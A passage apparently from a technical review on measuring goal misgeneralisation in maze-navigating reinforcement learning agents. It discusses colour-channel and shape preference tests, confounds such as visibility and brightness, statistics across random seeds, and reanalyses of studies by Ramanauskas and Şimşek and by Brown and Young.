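The test should record whether the agent reaches one object, the other or neither in each episode. Recording "neither" is only useful if the time limit is short enough for it to happen. The Maze episodes that Langosco and colleagues used could last 500 steps. If an agent moving at random takes 96 steps on average to reach an object, and is about equally likely to reach one at each step, it would fail to reach either within 500 steps in only 0.5% of episodes. With a limit of 20 steps, it would fail in about 81%, while a trained agent, which needs about four steps, would still almost always reach one. Researchers can also record full episodes and apply several time limits afterwards.

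Each agent's results should form a curve joining its scores for the objects in the series. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead plot preference share against mean episode length, with a separate plot for each pair of objects and a dot for each agent. These plots clearly show lost skill and unusual agents, but a reader cannot follow an agent from one plot to the next, and so cannot tell whether a gradient exists in individual agents or only in their average.

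### Checking what the agent receives

In the original maze, the software drew each picture at 512 × 512 pixels and shrank it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, which had 25 × 25 cells, each cell was then only two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inspected 100 randomly selected levels and found that the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When an object remained visible, it took up between one and four coloured pixels.

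A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the two objects disappear independently, both are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in another 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. Suppose an agent heads for whichever object it can see, and reaches either one equally often when it sees neither. Ignoring accidental contacts, its score for the gem depends on its real preference as follows:

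| Real preference | Gem reached first |
|---|---|
| Always the line | 45% |
| None | 65% |
| Always the gem | 85% |

The reported 89% is well above the score for an agent with no preference, so poor visibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a raw share can be misleading, since by this calculation even an agent that always prefers lines would reach the gem first almost half the time. The missing lines may also have affected training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a routine, such as following the left-hand wall, for finding the goal when it was out of sight.

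The original objects had other faults. The yellow line and the yellow gem were slightly different shades, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. Those pixels added some green to an object that should have had none, making it more like the trained line. This would have weakened the preference for the gem, so it cannot explain that preference. It would matter much more in a test of whether agents need the green channel at all.

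Size can also affect the choice. Burgert and colleagues point out a version of this problem in tests of *ImageNet* classifiers, where the textures in cue-conflict images cover the background as well as the object. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) tested size directly with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped to predict the correct class. When the two colours were equally reliable, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied on the circle too heavily even when it was the less reliable guide. A gem that covers more pixels than a line could have a similar advantage.

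Most of these faults are easy to find by examining the image after the software has shrunk it. The researcher should count the pixels in each object and list their values. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 5 × 5 mazes, the agent can see both shapes, and the pure colours remove the differences in shade. Brown and Young draw each cell of their 8 × 8 mazes at 16 × 16 pixels, which exactly fills the agent's 128 × 128 image. If two shapes cannot have equal areas, the researcher can train half the agents on the line and half on the gem to see whether the larger shape has an advantage in both cases.

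### Backgrounds and walls

An agent can detect an object only by its contrast with its surroundings. If the floor has a red value of 180, an object with a red value of 255 is 75 above the floor and an object with no red is 180 below it, so the object with no red stands out more in that channel.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze initially kept the original maze's background textures, which were unevenly spread across the three channels. Of 100 agents trained on a yellow line, most had a strong preference for a yellow gem over a red line, but many preferred a green line to the same gem. Another 100 agents, trained and tested on black backgrounds, gave much more similar results for the red and green lines. The textures therefore probably caused much of the earlier difference between the two lines, though the two sets of agents also had different seeds.

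A plain grey background removes the imbalance, but it changes what counts as a shared feature. Suppose the grey is (128, 128, 128). A yellow line is brighter than the floor in red and green and darker in blue, so its darkness in blue can also identify it. A red line shares that dark blue channel, which gives it two matches with yellow instead of one:

| Test colour | Channels shared with yellow on black | Channels shared with yellow on grey |
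|---|---|---|
| White | 2 | 2 |
| Red | 1 | 2 |
| Green | 1 | 2 |
| Cyan | 1 | 1 |
| Purple | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 0 (invisible) | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 |

The order of the series differs between the two backgrounds. To remove a channel on grey, the researcher must set it to the background's value of 128 instead of zero. Removing green from a yellow line this way gives (255, 128, 0), which looks orange to a person.

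Grey backgrounds help graded tests by giving all eight pure colours nearly the same total contrast, since each differs from mid-grey by 127 or 128 in every channel. No colour then stands out simply because more of its channels are lit. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a yellow line and 100 on a red one in this setting, and found that agents lost much more navigational skill on grey than on the other backgrounds. The difference between red and green lines disappeared, as expected, but the weaker navigation makes the remaining preferences harder to interpret.

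Walls and other fixed parts of the maze can cause the same kind of trouble. In Brown and Young's mazes, the walls and a quarter of the test objects are black. Black was the weakest feature, and agents trained on black goals generalised by shape. This could mean that black is hard to learn from, or that agents learned to avoid it because they cannot walk through walls. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found another asymmetry in mazes with black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a red line to a green one lost some skill, whereas those with the opposite preference did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colour of the walls, or of the mouse that represents the agent, caused the difference.

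Repeating the experiment with walls of a different colour would test both suspicions. If black objects become more attractive to the agents when the walls are no longer black, the low score is due to the black walls rather than to the colour itself. The agents would need to train in the recoloured mazes too, because changing the walls only in the test could impair their navigation.

### Separating overlap from brightness

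Removing channels also dims an object. The channel values of a white pixel add up to 765, compared with 510 for yellow and 255 for red. For an agent trained on white, channel overlap and total brightness rise together across all the pure colours, so tests using only those colours cannot separate the two, and an agent that heads for the brightest object would produce a perfect gradient.

Evidence from other networks suggests that brightness could affect which object an agent turns towards. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* used artificial inputs, each a list of 100 numbers that combined two features. When the features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. If the difference in amplitude was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less reliable. The effect grew with the depth of the network. These experiments tested what networks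 learn when one feature is stronger in training, so they do not prove that a trained agent will turn towards a brighter object in a test.

The remedy is to vary the two separately. In the following design, the agent trains on a grey line with the values (80, 80, 80), on a black background:

| Channels shared with the trained line | Values add up to 240 | Values add up to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (80, 80, 80), the trained line | (40, 40, 40) |
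| 2 | (120, 120, 0) | (60, 60, 0) |
| 1 | (240, 0, 0) | (120, 0, 0) |

Comparisons within a column vary the overlap and hold brightness constant, while comparisons within a row vary brightness and hold the overlap constant. The brightness sum should weight the three colour channels equally, because formulas for human-perceived brightness weight green more than blue, and there is no reason to expect an agent to share this sensitivity.

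The most useful pairs set the dim grey line, (40, 40, 40), against a bright line in a single channel. The grey line has more channels in common with the trained line but only half the total brightness. The comparison has to include all three bright colours, because an agent that relies on red would choose the bright red line and could pass for one that follows brightness:

| Rule | Against (240, 0, 0) | Against (0, 240, 0) | Against (0, 0, 240) |
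|---|---|---|---|
| Follow total brightness | Bright line | Bright line | Bright line |
| Count shared channels | Grey line | Grey line | Grey line |
| Follow red only | Bright line | Grey line | Grey line |

This design still cannot test Ghirlanda and Enquist's version of overlap, which multiplies the activity that two stimuli cause. After training on (80, 80, 80), that overlap is always 80 times the test object's total brightness, so predictions based on overlap and on brightness are identical. Training on yellow separates them, because a red line and a blue line can be equally bright, but only the red one overlaps with yellow.

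Some existing comparisons hold brightness constant. Brightness cannot explain why certain agents trained on a red line seemed to avoid blue and green ones, because each line's colour values add up to 255. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested agents trained on a white line with red, yellow and white lines, which differ in brightness, so brightness could explain those results.

### Routes and positions

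The original mazes have no loops, so one object can block the only route to the other. The simplified mazes avoid this because they have no dead ends. Brown and Young's method makes each cell a wall with a probability of 0.2 and rejects any maze with an open cell that the agent cannot reach. These mazes are fairly open, but the method does not guarantee a route around each object.

Even with a clear route, one object is often closer than the other. Random placement evens this out over many levels, but each choice remains hard to interpret. It is better to run each level twice, swapping the two objects between runs. An agent that always goes to the nearest object, or always to the top right-hand corner, then scores exactly 50% if it acts the same way both times. An agent that follows one particular object changes its destination when the objects swap places. The software can also calculate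 from the layout how often the shortest route to one object passes through the other, which gives an estimate of accidental contact for each set of mazes.

### Forced choices and lost agents

A preference share can hide how many episodes ended at either object. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual cue-conflict score for this reason in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The score divides the number of answers that match the shape by the number that match either the shape or the texture. A classifier that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore scores 80%, as does one that identifies 80% and 20%. In a maze, an agent that reaches the line in 8 episodes, the gem in 2 and neither in 90 would also have a share of 80% if the researcher discarded those 90.

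Limiting the possible answers causes a related distortion. If a classifier's three best guesses for a picture are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and the test accepts only cat or dog, the recorded answer is "cat" even though the classifier's first choice was "rabbit". Kim and colleagues measured this effect in a group of standard image networks. On average, the networks identified 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the cue-conflict images when they could choose any label, and 20% and 30% when the labels were restricted. Based on those averages, restricting the labels raises the apparent preference for shape from about 16% to 40% without any change in the networks.

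A small maze similarly restricts the answers, because an agent that seeks neither object will soon bump into one. Burgert and colleagues gave their human participants a "not clear" button. The nearest equivalent for a maze agent is a larger maze with a short time limit, where it can easily avoid both objects.

Lost skill can also look like a weak preference. Suppose an agent strongly prefers the line in half of the levels, where it scores 80%, and moves at random in the other half, where it scores 50%. Its overall score is 65%, the same as that of an agent with a moderate preference everywhere. However, its episodes would average about 50 steps, compared with 4 for the other agent.

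It is better to report the share for all episodes alongside the share for short ones, with the distribution of episode lengths, than to discard the long episodes. Short episodes are more common when an object is close to the starting point, so keeping only those selects levels in which distance may have determined which object the agent reached. If the agent still reaches the trained object quickly in the same mazes, its long episodes are due to the test objects and not to a general loss of skill.

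### How many levels and how many agents

For one agent tested on n levels, the standard error of its preference share p is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a share of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 levels and 5 points for 100 levels. It shows how precisely the test has measured that agent, but doesn't measure how much the result would vary if another agent were trained the same way with a different seed.

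Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to an individual rat and a training algorithm to a subspecies. Running one rat through a maze a thousand times shows a great deal about that rat but little about the subspecies. Agents from the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and encounter different data. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, the seed changes both the weights and the training levels, so their results cannot show which causes a change in preference. Varying one while holding the other fixed would separate their effects.

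The number of agents usually limits the precision of the average. Suppose half of all agents have a true share of 20% and the other half 80%, so the standard deviation across agents is 30 points. If ten agents each play 1,000 levels, the standard error of the mean is about 9.5 points, because the sample contains only ten agents. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would wrongly give about 0.5 points. Spreading the same number of episodes over 100 agents reduces the standard error to about 3 points.

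Training agents takes a lot of computing time. Simplifying the maze cut each training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, so training a hundred agents takes roughly 67 hours instead of 4,000. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the simpler maze may produce less varied behaviour, but without it they would have struggled to train enough agents to discover how much the random seed matters.

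The number of agents needed depends on the question. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain how to calculate the number needed to compare two algorithms, and warn that standard tests can misjudge their own error rates when the data break their assumptions. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarks in reinforcement learning, concludes that each combination of algorithm and environment needs at least 100 seeds. With fewer, confidence intervals calculated by resampling the observed runs missed the true value too often. That figure comes from comparing the performance of several algorithms across several environments, so it is not a rule for preference tests. But preferences that fall into two clusters are also far from the bell-shaped distribution many tests assume.

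When agents' results form clusters, the mean can be misleading even if its confidence interval is narrow. If half of 100 agents are at 20% and the other half at 80%, the mean is 50%, with a confidence interval of about 44% to 56%. The next agent will almost certainly fall outside that interval. Researchers should report how many agents fall into each cluster as well as the mean.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. They acknowledge this limitation and argue that having many similar sequences with shared features partly makes up for it. This argument works reasonably well for averages over all 298 agents. It is weaker for the 12 agents that trained on a single goal without a distractor, because only three of them trained on any given shape, and differences between three agents could easily come from their seeds.

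Their estimates of individual preferences are also uncertain, because they run only 100 episodes per pair. When they check how often a model predicts the preferred object, they exclude pairs in which the two objects' shares of episodes differ by less than 10 percentage points. But if every episode ends at an object, an agent with no preference would still reach that threshold by chance in about 37% of pairs.

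Dropping agents that perform badly can also spoil the test. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers commonly exclude poor performers, partly because they have identified genes that impair performance on particular tasks, and that reinforcement learning has no comparable justification. It is safer to decide before the test what counts as competent on the trained object, and to report how many agents failed to meet that standard. Agents that lose their skill only when they meet a partial match should stay in the results.

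### Looking for unusual agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 512 agents on 11 pairs of objects and took two measurements of each agent on each pair, 11,264 in total. They then looked for unusual agents by sorting the measurements and running several programs that detect clusters and outliers. In a search this large, some agents will look unusual by chance.

The random choice of levels can easily explain an agent's slight unusual preference, but not a strong one. If all 512 agents were indifferent in all 11 tests, about 15 of the 5,632 preference shares would still fall more than three standard errors from 50% (below about 45% or above about 55%), but a share of 80% would be practically impossible.

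Circular preferences can appear by chance. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, with shares between 45% and 50%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call this almost certainly a statistical artefact. If an agent is indifferent between three objects and the results of the three pairwise comparisons are independent, the eight possible patterns of winners are equally likely. Two of them are cycles, so a quarter of indifferent agents would appear to have circular preferences.

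To confirm that an agent is unusual, the researcher should retest it on levels not used in the search. An exaggerated score will usually move back towards the average, while a real preference will remain. Retesting cannot establish how common such agents are, which requires a new set of seeds. A behaviour seen once in 512 agents could have a true frequency anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. A 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-500 behaviour at least once would require training about 1,500 agents.

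## Colour-channel tests across hundreds of retrained agents

The main evidence on whether maze agents respond to shared colour channels comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who trained just over 1,000 agents in their simplified maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. The agents belong to six groups:

| Trained to reach | Background | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 |
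| Yellow line | Black | 100 |
| White line | Black | 512 |
| Red line | Black | 100 |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Grey | 100 |

Within a group, the agents differed only in their random seed. All learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and earned a reward only for reaching the goal. Their networks have no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. In the tests, each agent played 1,000 unseen levels with each pair of objects, and a share of 80% or 20% again counts as full preference for one object or the other.

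### Lines against a yellow gem

The first agent trained on a yellow line reached a yellow gem before a red line 81% of the time and took four steps on average. This reproduced the preference that Langosco and colleagues reported in the original maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each on textured backgrounds and gave them a choice between the gem and a red, green or blue line.

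With the red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem and navigated well. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. With the green line, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Agent-3016 and Agent-3472, identified by their seeds, made opposite choices in this test, and both were fully competent. Both had been trained the same way, so a designer who looked only at their training scores could not have predicted the difference.

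Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that each agent had learned to detect the yellow line mainly through one of its two lit channels. Agents that used green would prefer the green line, and agents that used red would prefer the gem, because a green line is dark in the red channel. This explains the agents that chose the gem, but it is incomplete for those that chose the green line. A yellow gem is as bright in the green channel as a green line, so an agent that only looked for something bright in green should have no preference between them.

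A preference for the green line needs something more, and shape is the obvious candidate. The green channel of a green line is identical to that of the yellow line the agent trained on, while the gem has an unfamiliar shape there. So an agent could rely on the green channel alone and still choose by shape within it. The following table gives the choices that each rule predicts for an agent trained on a yellow line against a black background:

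| What the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red channel, ignores shape | No preference | Gem | Red line |
| Red channel, favours lines | Red line | Gem | Red line |
| Green channel, ignores shape | Gem | No preference | Green line |
| Green channel, favours lines | Gem | Green line | Green line |
| Both channels equally, ignores shape | Gem | Gem | No preference |

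Only the agents that favoured lines chose a line over the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents misgeneralise mostly through colour, but those that chose the green line probably used both features. The colour channel determined which objects they could detect, and shape determined which of those they approached. Alternatively, red may have counted against the gem for some agents, perhaps because parts of the background are reddish.

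The blue line shares no lit channel with yellow, and all the agents preferred the gem to it, but some took much longer to finish their episodes. If these agents had accepted any yellow object as their goal, they should have gone straight to the gem, as they had gone straight to the yellow line in training. Perhaps the gem was not a complete substitute for the yellow line, or the blue line may have confused them, for example by looking like a wall. Testing the same agents with the gem alone would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that is still slow without the blue line must have trouble with the gem itself.

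On black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. The blue line again caused agents to lose skill, more so than on textured backgrounds.

### The red line against the green line

To test channel reliance more directly, Ramanauskas and Şimşek left out the gem and gave the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line of the same shape. Each line shares one colour channel with yellow. About as many agents preferred the red line as the green one. Many others had no strong preference, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek interpret as a sign that those agents had learned through both channels.

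A roughly even split among only 100 agents is an imprecise estimate. Even if exactly half had preferred green, the proportion in a much larger group could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

If channel reliance also explains the choice between the gem and the red line, an agent that relies on green should choose both the green line and the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression. Preference for the green line over the red line accounted for 56% of the variance in preference for the gem over the red line (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75). They considered the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected.

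Sampling error explains very little of the other 44%. The standard errors are at most 1.6 percentage points, so even if the agents' shares had a standard deviation of only 10 points, sampling error would account for less than 3% of the variance.

Some of the unexplained variation may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. An agent that uses red alone and ignores shape should choose the green line 20% of the time and the gem 50% of the time. For an agent that uses green alone, both figures should be 80%. A line through these two points predicts that an agent with no preference between red and green will choose the gem 65% of the time. But if that agent adds up both channels, it should choose the gem up to 80% of the time, because the gem shares two lit channels with the trained line and the red line shares only one. Many agents had no strong preference between red and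 green, so the curve could have a large effect.

Differences in how much the agents use shape would add more variation. Among agents that rely on the red channel, those that ignore shape should choose the gem 50% of the time, while those that strongly favour lines should choose it only 20% of the time. The regression uses a single measure of colour preference, so it cannot separate these two groups.

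The 56% may also overstate the role of channels, because both tests contain a red line. An agent that avoids red lines for any reason will score high on both, which produces a correlation whether or not the agent relies on green. Comparing the red line's share against the gem with the green line's share against the gem would be more informative. If channel reliance drives the choices, agents with a high share for one line should have a low share for the other. Both of those tests contain the gem, so an agent strongly drawn to gems would have a low share for both lines, which makes the correlation more positive. A negative correlation despite this would be good evidence for channel reliance.

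Agent-8894 is the clearest exception to the regression. It preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had relied on the green channel alone, it would have preferred the gem to the red line, because the gem is bright in that channel and the red line is dark. If it had relied on the red channel alone, it would have preferred the red line to the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent had learned to prefer both lines and green, but lines more strongly.

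Adding up feature values expresses the same idea. Let r and g be the values of the red and green channels and s the value of the line shape, and suppose the gem's shape has no value. The red line is then worth r + s, the green line g + s and the yellow gem r + g. The agent prefers the green line to the red line if g > r, and the red line to the gem if s > g, so all its choices follow if s > g > r. An agent that adds up features can therefore behave like Agent-8894 if shape is one of the features and is worth more than either channel.

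Even a complete list of an agent's features might not predict every choice. Dorn and colleagues (2023) report in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and often chose between them inexplicably. They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. In the maze, details of the layout might determine whether an agent with a share of 50% chooses red or green.

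### The white-line series

Each of the 512 agents trained on a white line took 11 tests. Three of these form the graded series, which paired a white gem with a red, a yellow or a white line. The other eight paired one line with another.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek published scatter plots without means, counts or a table of shares, so readers can't recover the exact distributions from the paper. The plots also don't show each agent's curve, but readers could calculate it from the released trained models, data and code.

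Their remarks about unusual agents still reveal a lot about the rest, because an agent only stands out if most others behave differently. Two of these remarks are directly relevant to the graded series. The next table shows the predictions of several rules, assuming that an agent always heads for the object with the higher value, that each channel the agent uses is worth 1, and that the gem's shape is worth nothing.

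| Rule | Red line or white gem | Yellow line or white gem | White line or white gem | White line or yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds channels, line shape worth 0.5 | Gem | Gem | Line | White |
| Adds channels, line shape worth 1.5 | Gem | Line | Line | White |
| Adds channels, line shape worth 2.5 | Line | Line | Line | White |
| Needs all three channels, ignores shape | Gem | Gem | No preference | White |
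| Uses blue alone, ignores shape | Gem | Gem | No preference | White |
| Uses red alone, ignores shape | No preference | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Uses red alone, favours lines | Line | Line | Line | No preference |

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line and remained highly capable. This counts against the idea that each agent picked one colour channel at random. About 171 agents would then have relied on blue, where a yellow line is invisible, and they should have gone for the gem. The result also counts against the idea that many agents needed all three channels and ignored shape, because those agents would have chosen the gem too.

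Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek infer that these agents ignored the blue channel, the only one in which the two lines differ. But if every agent relied on a single channel, the roughly 341 agents that relied on red or green would also be unable to tell the lines apart. The results they describe include no such group. They do list two more agents without any colour preference, Agent-2505 and Agent-9986, which brings the total to four.

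Most of the agents trained on white therefore seem to have responded to at least two channels. An agent must use blue to prefer the white line to the yellow one, and it must use something other than blue to avoid strongly preferring the white gem to the yellow line. The rules in the table that fit both observations are those in which the agent adds up channels and the line shape is worth more than a single channel. This is surprising because the experiment is best known for showing that agents rely on a single channel.

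The inference has weak points. Agent-439 was unique only among highly capable agents, so others may have preferred the gem but taken longer to reach it. An agent that uses only blue might also get lost when the one object it can see is not a line. A moderate preference for the gem would not have counted as strong. For example, the earlier calculation gave the yellow line a 36% share for agents that add up channels, ignore shape and choose with some randomness, well above the 20% of a full preference for the gem. Testing the white line against the white gem could identify these agents, because they should have no preference between objects of the same colour.

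It is unclear whether individual agents respond in steps or slopes. The table shows that the shape of an agent's curve would not show how it matches features. If an agent adds up channels, values the line shape at 1.5 and always chooses the more valuable object, its share jumps from 20% for the red line to 80% for the yellow one and stays there, which is a step even though the agent responds to every feature separately. With more randomness in its choices, the same agent would produce a slope. The position of the step shows how many missing channels outweigh the line shape.

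Researchers could use the released data to sort agents by their results across all 11 tests. An agent that depends on green should prefer the green line to the red and be indifferent between the yellow and white lines. An agent that uses all the channels about equally should be indifferent between any two lines with one lit channel and prefer the white line to the yellow. The two agents might have the same share in one of the tests against the gem.

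### Agents that failed on single-channel lines

An agent's dependence on a feature may not show in its preference shares, but it sometimes shows in its episode lengths. Agent-2875 had learned to reach the white line, yet it performed worse than a randomly moving agent when both lines were lit in only one channel. It also strongly preferred purple lines, which are lit in red and blue.

This is close to what an agent would do if one matching channel were not enough for it to recognise the goal. Agent-2875 might still be adding up channels but respond only when the total passes a threshold, or it might need a particular combination, such as red and blue together. Its lack of memory could explain why it did worse than random. An agent that cannot remember where it has been, and that nearly always makes the same move when it sees the same image, can go back and forth between two cells until time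 runs out, whereas an agent moving at random eventually reaches an object.

Two other agents show the difference between preferring a channel and depending on it. Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both very strongly preferred blue lines. When they had to choose between a red line and a green one, with no blue in either, Agent-1278 could no longer navigate, but Agent-410 could. Agent-410 could evidently use another channel to navigate to an object. A test that always included a blue line would not have revealed this difference.

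Even Agent-1278 may have relied on more than brightness in the blue channel. If that were all it needed, it should have gone straight to the white gem when the alternative was a yellow line, but Agent-439 was the only capable agent that did. Agent-1278 may also have needed the line shape, or it may have been able to use red and green when they were lit together.

Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test. It apparently accepted a line in any colour. Agent-9986 also had no colour preference, but it was much less capable when the colours had only one lit channel.

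All these explanations are uncertain, because several internal rules could produce the same few choices. Researchers could test the explanations by giving the released models new pairs of objects.

### Agents trained on one channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against a black background. The agents could detect the line only through the red channel, so the researchers expected no goal misgeneralisation. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. Roughly half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers write that they cannot explain this result.

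The yellow line and the red gem are equally bright in the red channel, so agents that detect only red should be indifferent, each with a share near 50%. Instead, different seeds produced different preferences, although the training offered only one channel. This result is a serious problem for the claim that differences between agents come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

Differences in agents' use of shape could explain why some chose the yellow line. Its red channel is identical to that of the trained red line, so an agent that had learned the shape would pick it over the gem. But these differences alone cannot explain why other agents preferred the gem, because agents that ignored shape should have been indifferent. Something about the yellow line must have led them to avoid it, and the only feature it has that the red line lacked is the lit green channel.

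The elemental and configural accounts treat this added channel differently. The trained object has two features, shape and red, which are assumed here to be equally salient. On the elemental account, the yellow line has a value of 1 and the red gem has a value of 1/2. On the configural account, the yellow line's similarity to the trained line is 2/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, and the red gem's is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Both accounts therefore predict that the agent will choose the yellow line.

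The elemental and configural accounts differ for an agent that ignores shape. Under the elemental account, the yellow line and the red gem both have a value of 1, because green has never gained value. Under the configural account, the line has a value of 1/2 and the gem has a value of 1, so the agent should choose the gem. Agents that generalise by overall similarity could therefore make different choices if shape matters a lot to some of them and hardly at all to others. The elemental account can produce the same difference only if green has a negative value for some agents.

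A negative value is plausible because some of these agents seemed to avoid blue and green lines, perhaps taking them for walls. If they did, the green in a yellow line might have deterred them too. The released data could test this, since the agents that avoided green lines most strongly should then be the ones that chose the red gem over the yellow line.

Another possible explanation is how the networks process colour. The agents use convolutional networks, in which each first-layer filter multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate weights and adds the results. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. A red line on a black background has zeros in green and blue, so its pixels don't change the green and blue weights. The walls and the mouse may change those weights, but otherwise they keep their random starting values. When a yellow line appears, its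 green channel could raise the response in one agent and lower it in another. Different seeds would then produce different preferences without any agent having chosen between channels.

Agent-1983's behaviour suggests that responses to unused channels can arise in training. This agent, from the same group, had never trained on a blue object, but it slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem and navigated capably to a blue line when the alternative was a green line. A preference for lines could explain the first result but not the second, where both objects were lines.

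### How arbitrary is the choice of channel?

In their abstract, Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the agents' behaviour to detecting the goal "through a specific colour channel" and say the choice of channel is arbitrary. Their experiments support some parts of this claim much better than others.

There is good evidence that the training task does not determine how the agent uses colour. On black backgrounds, some agents trained on a yellow line preferred red and others preferred green, although they differed only in their random seed. Both groups succeeded in training. A designer who retrained an agent with the same code could therefore get a different preference.

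The background seems to influence which colour channel an agent learns to use, and the seed determines the choice among the remaining possibilities. On textured backgrounds, the green line did much better against the gem than the red line did, which suggests that agents used green more often than red. This difference largely disappeared on black backgrounds.

The claim that an agent uses one specific channel is weaker still. Many of the agents trained on yellow had no strong preference between red and green lines, and the agents trained on white mostly seem to have used several channels. Shape must also play some part when agents choose a green line over a yellow gem. It fits more of the results to say that agents give different weights to several channels and to shape, depending on the seed and the surroundings, and that reliance on a single channel is an extreme case.

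The agents trained on red also limit the claim. Their goal was lit in only one channel, but their preferences still varied, and even a perfect account of channel choice would not explain that variation.

To establish that an agent uses a specific colour channel, researchers would have to intervene on the channels separately. For example, they could switch off the green channel of the whole image in the original training task and measure how much longer the agent takes to reach the yellow line. An agent that relies on green should get lost, while one that relies on red should hardly change. The test has no competing object, so a preference for one shape or colour could not affect the outcome.

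### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments, or a reply to them, between 2024 and October 2026. The closest later study is by Brown and Young, who do not cite Ramanauskas and Şimşek. Brown and Young found that shape tends to matter more than colour, which fits the signs that the agents trained on white used shape, but their network, shapes and maze were different.

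Brown and Young's experiment also cannot test channel overlap, because objects of different colours never share a lit channel. Red, green and blue are each lit in one channel, and black in none. The experiment used only one seed for each way of training, so it doesn't show how preferences vary with the seed. However, it found that training on one feature could raise or lower the value of another that was absent from training, which makes it more plausible that some agents trained on a red line acquired a response to green.

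Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide independent evidence that the number of channels affects what an agent learns. In one of their environments, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese lies on a dish in most training levels, so going to the dish is a proxy goal that usually works. The agent receives a stack of grids that mark where things are, rather than a colour image. One grid marks the cheese, and the researchers varied the number of identical grids that marked the dish.

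When the dish had one grid, like the cheese, agents learned fairly well to seek the cheese, even if the two were rarely apart in training. Giving the dish more grids made agents trained by the standard method, on a fixed mixture of levels, significantly more likely to seek the dish. The extra grids contained no new information, so the repetition itself must have made the dish easier to learn.

This supports the idea that an object represented in more channels has an advantage in learning. It does not show whether agents pick one channel or combine several. If an agent picked one of seven grids at random, six of which marked the dish, it would pick the dish six times out of seven. If it learned from all the grids at once, the dish would also gain value faster because six of them marked it. The experiment shows how channels affect learning, whereas the white-line series measures how a trained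 agent responds when channels disappear.

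## Choices among all pairs of colour and shape combinations

In their maze study, published in May 2026, Brown and Young combined four colours (black, red, green and blue) with six shapes (cross, plus, diamond, ring, circle and hollow diamond) to make 24 objects. They had each trained agent choose between every pair. These choices can be used to estimate how much a shared colour and a shared shape each affect an agent's choices, which isn't possible with only one line and one gem.

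Twelve of the 24 objects served as goals in training. These were the first four shapes in black, red and blue. Some agents trained on one goal, and others trained on one goal and then a second. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that was not the goal. Brown and Young call each training history a pipeline, and they trained one agent on each of 298 pipelines. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Each episode ended at one object, the other or neither.

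For an agent trained on a red cross, one test object has both trained features, eight have one and 15 have neither. Of the eight, three are crosses in another colour and five are red objects of another shape. If agents only counted shared features, they would treat all eight alike.

### Turning choices into scores

Brown and Young summarise each agent's choices with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. Each object gets one score V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

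P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

An agent may reach neither object, an outcome with no equivalent in chess, so Brown and Young treat "neither" as an extra competitor. They split each result into three contests by leaving out one outcome at a time. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 10 and neither in 30. A beats B in 60 of 70 episodes (86%) and "neither" in 60 of 90 (67%), while B beats "neither" in 10 of 40 (25%). They set the score of "neither" to zero, so an object's score is positive if the agent is more likely to reach it than to let the episode run out, and negative if the agent is less likely to. This distinguishes an agent that mildly prefers one of two attractive objects from one that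 has little interest in either.

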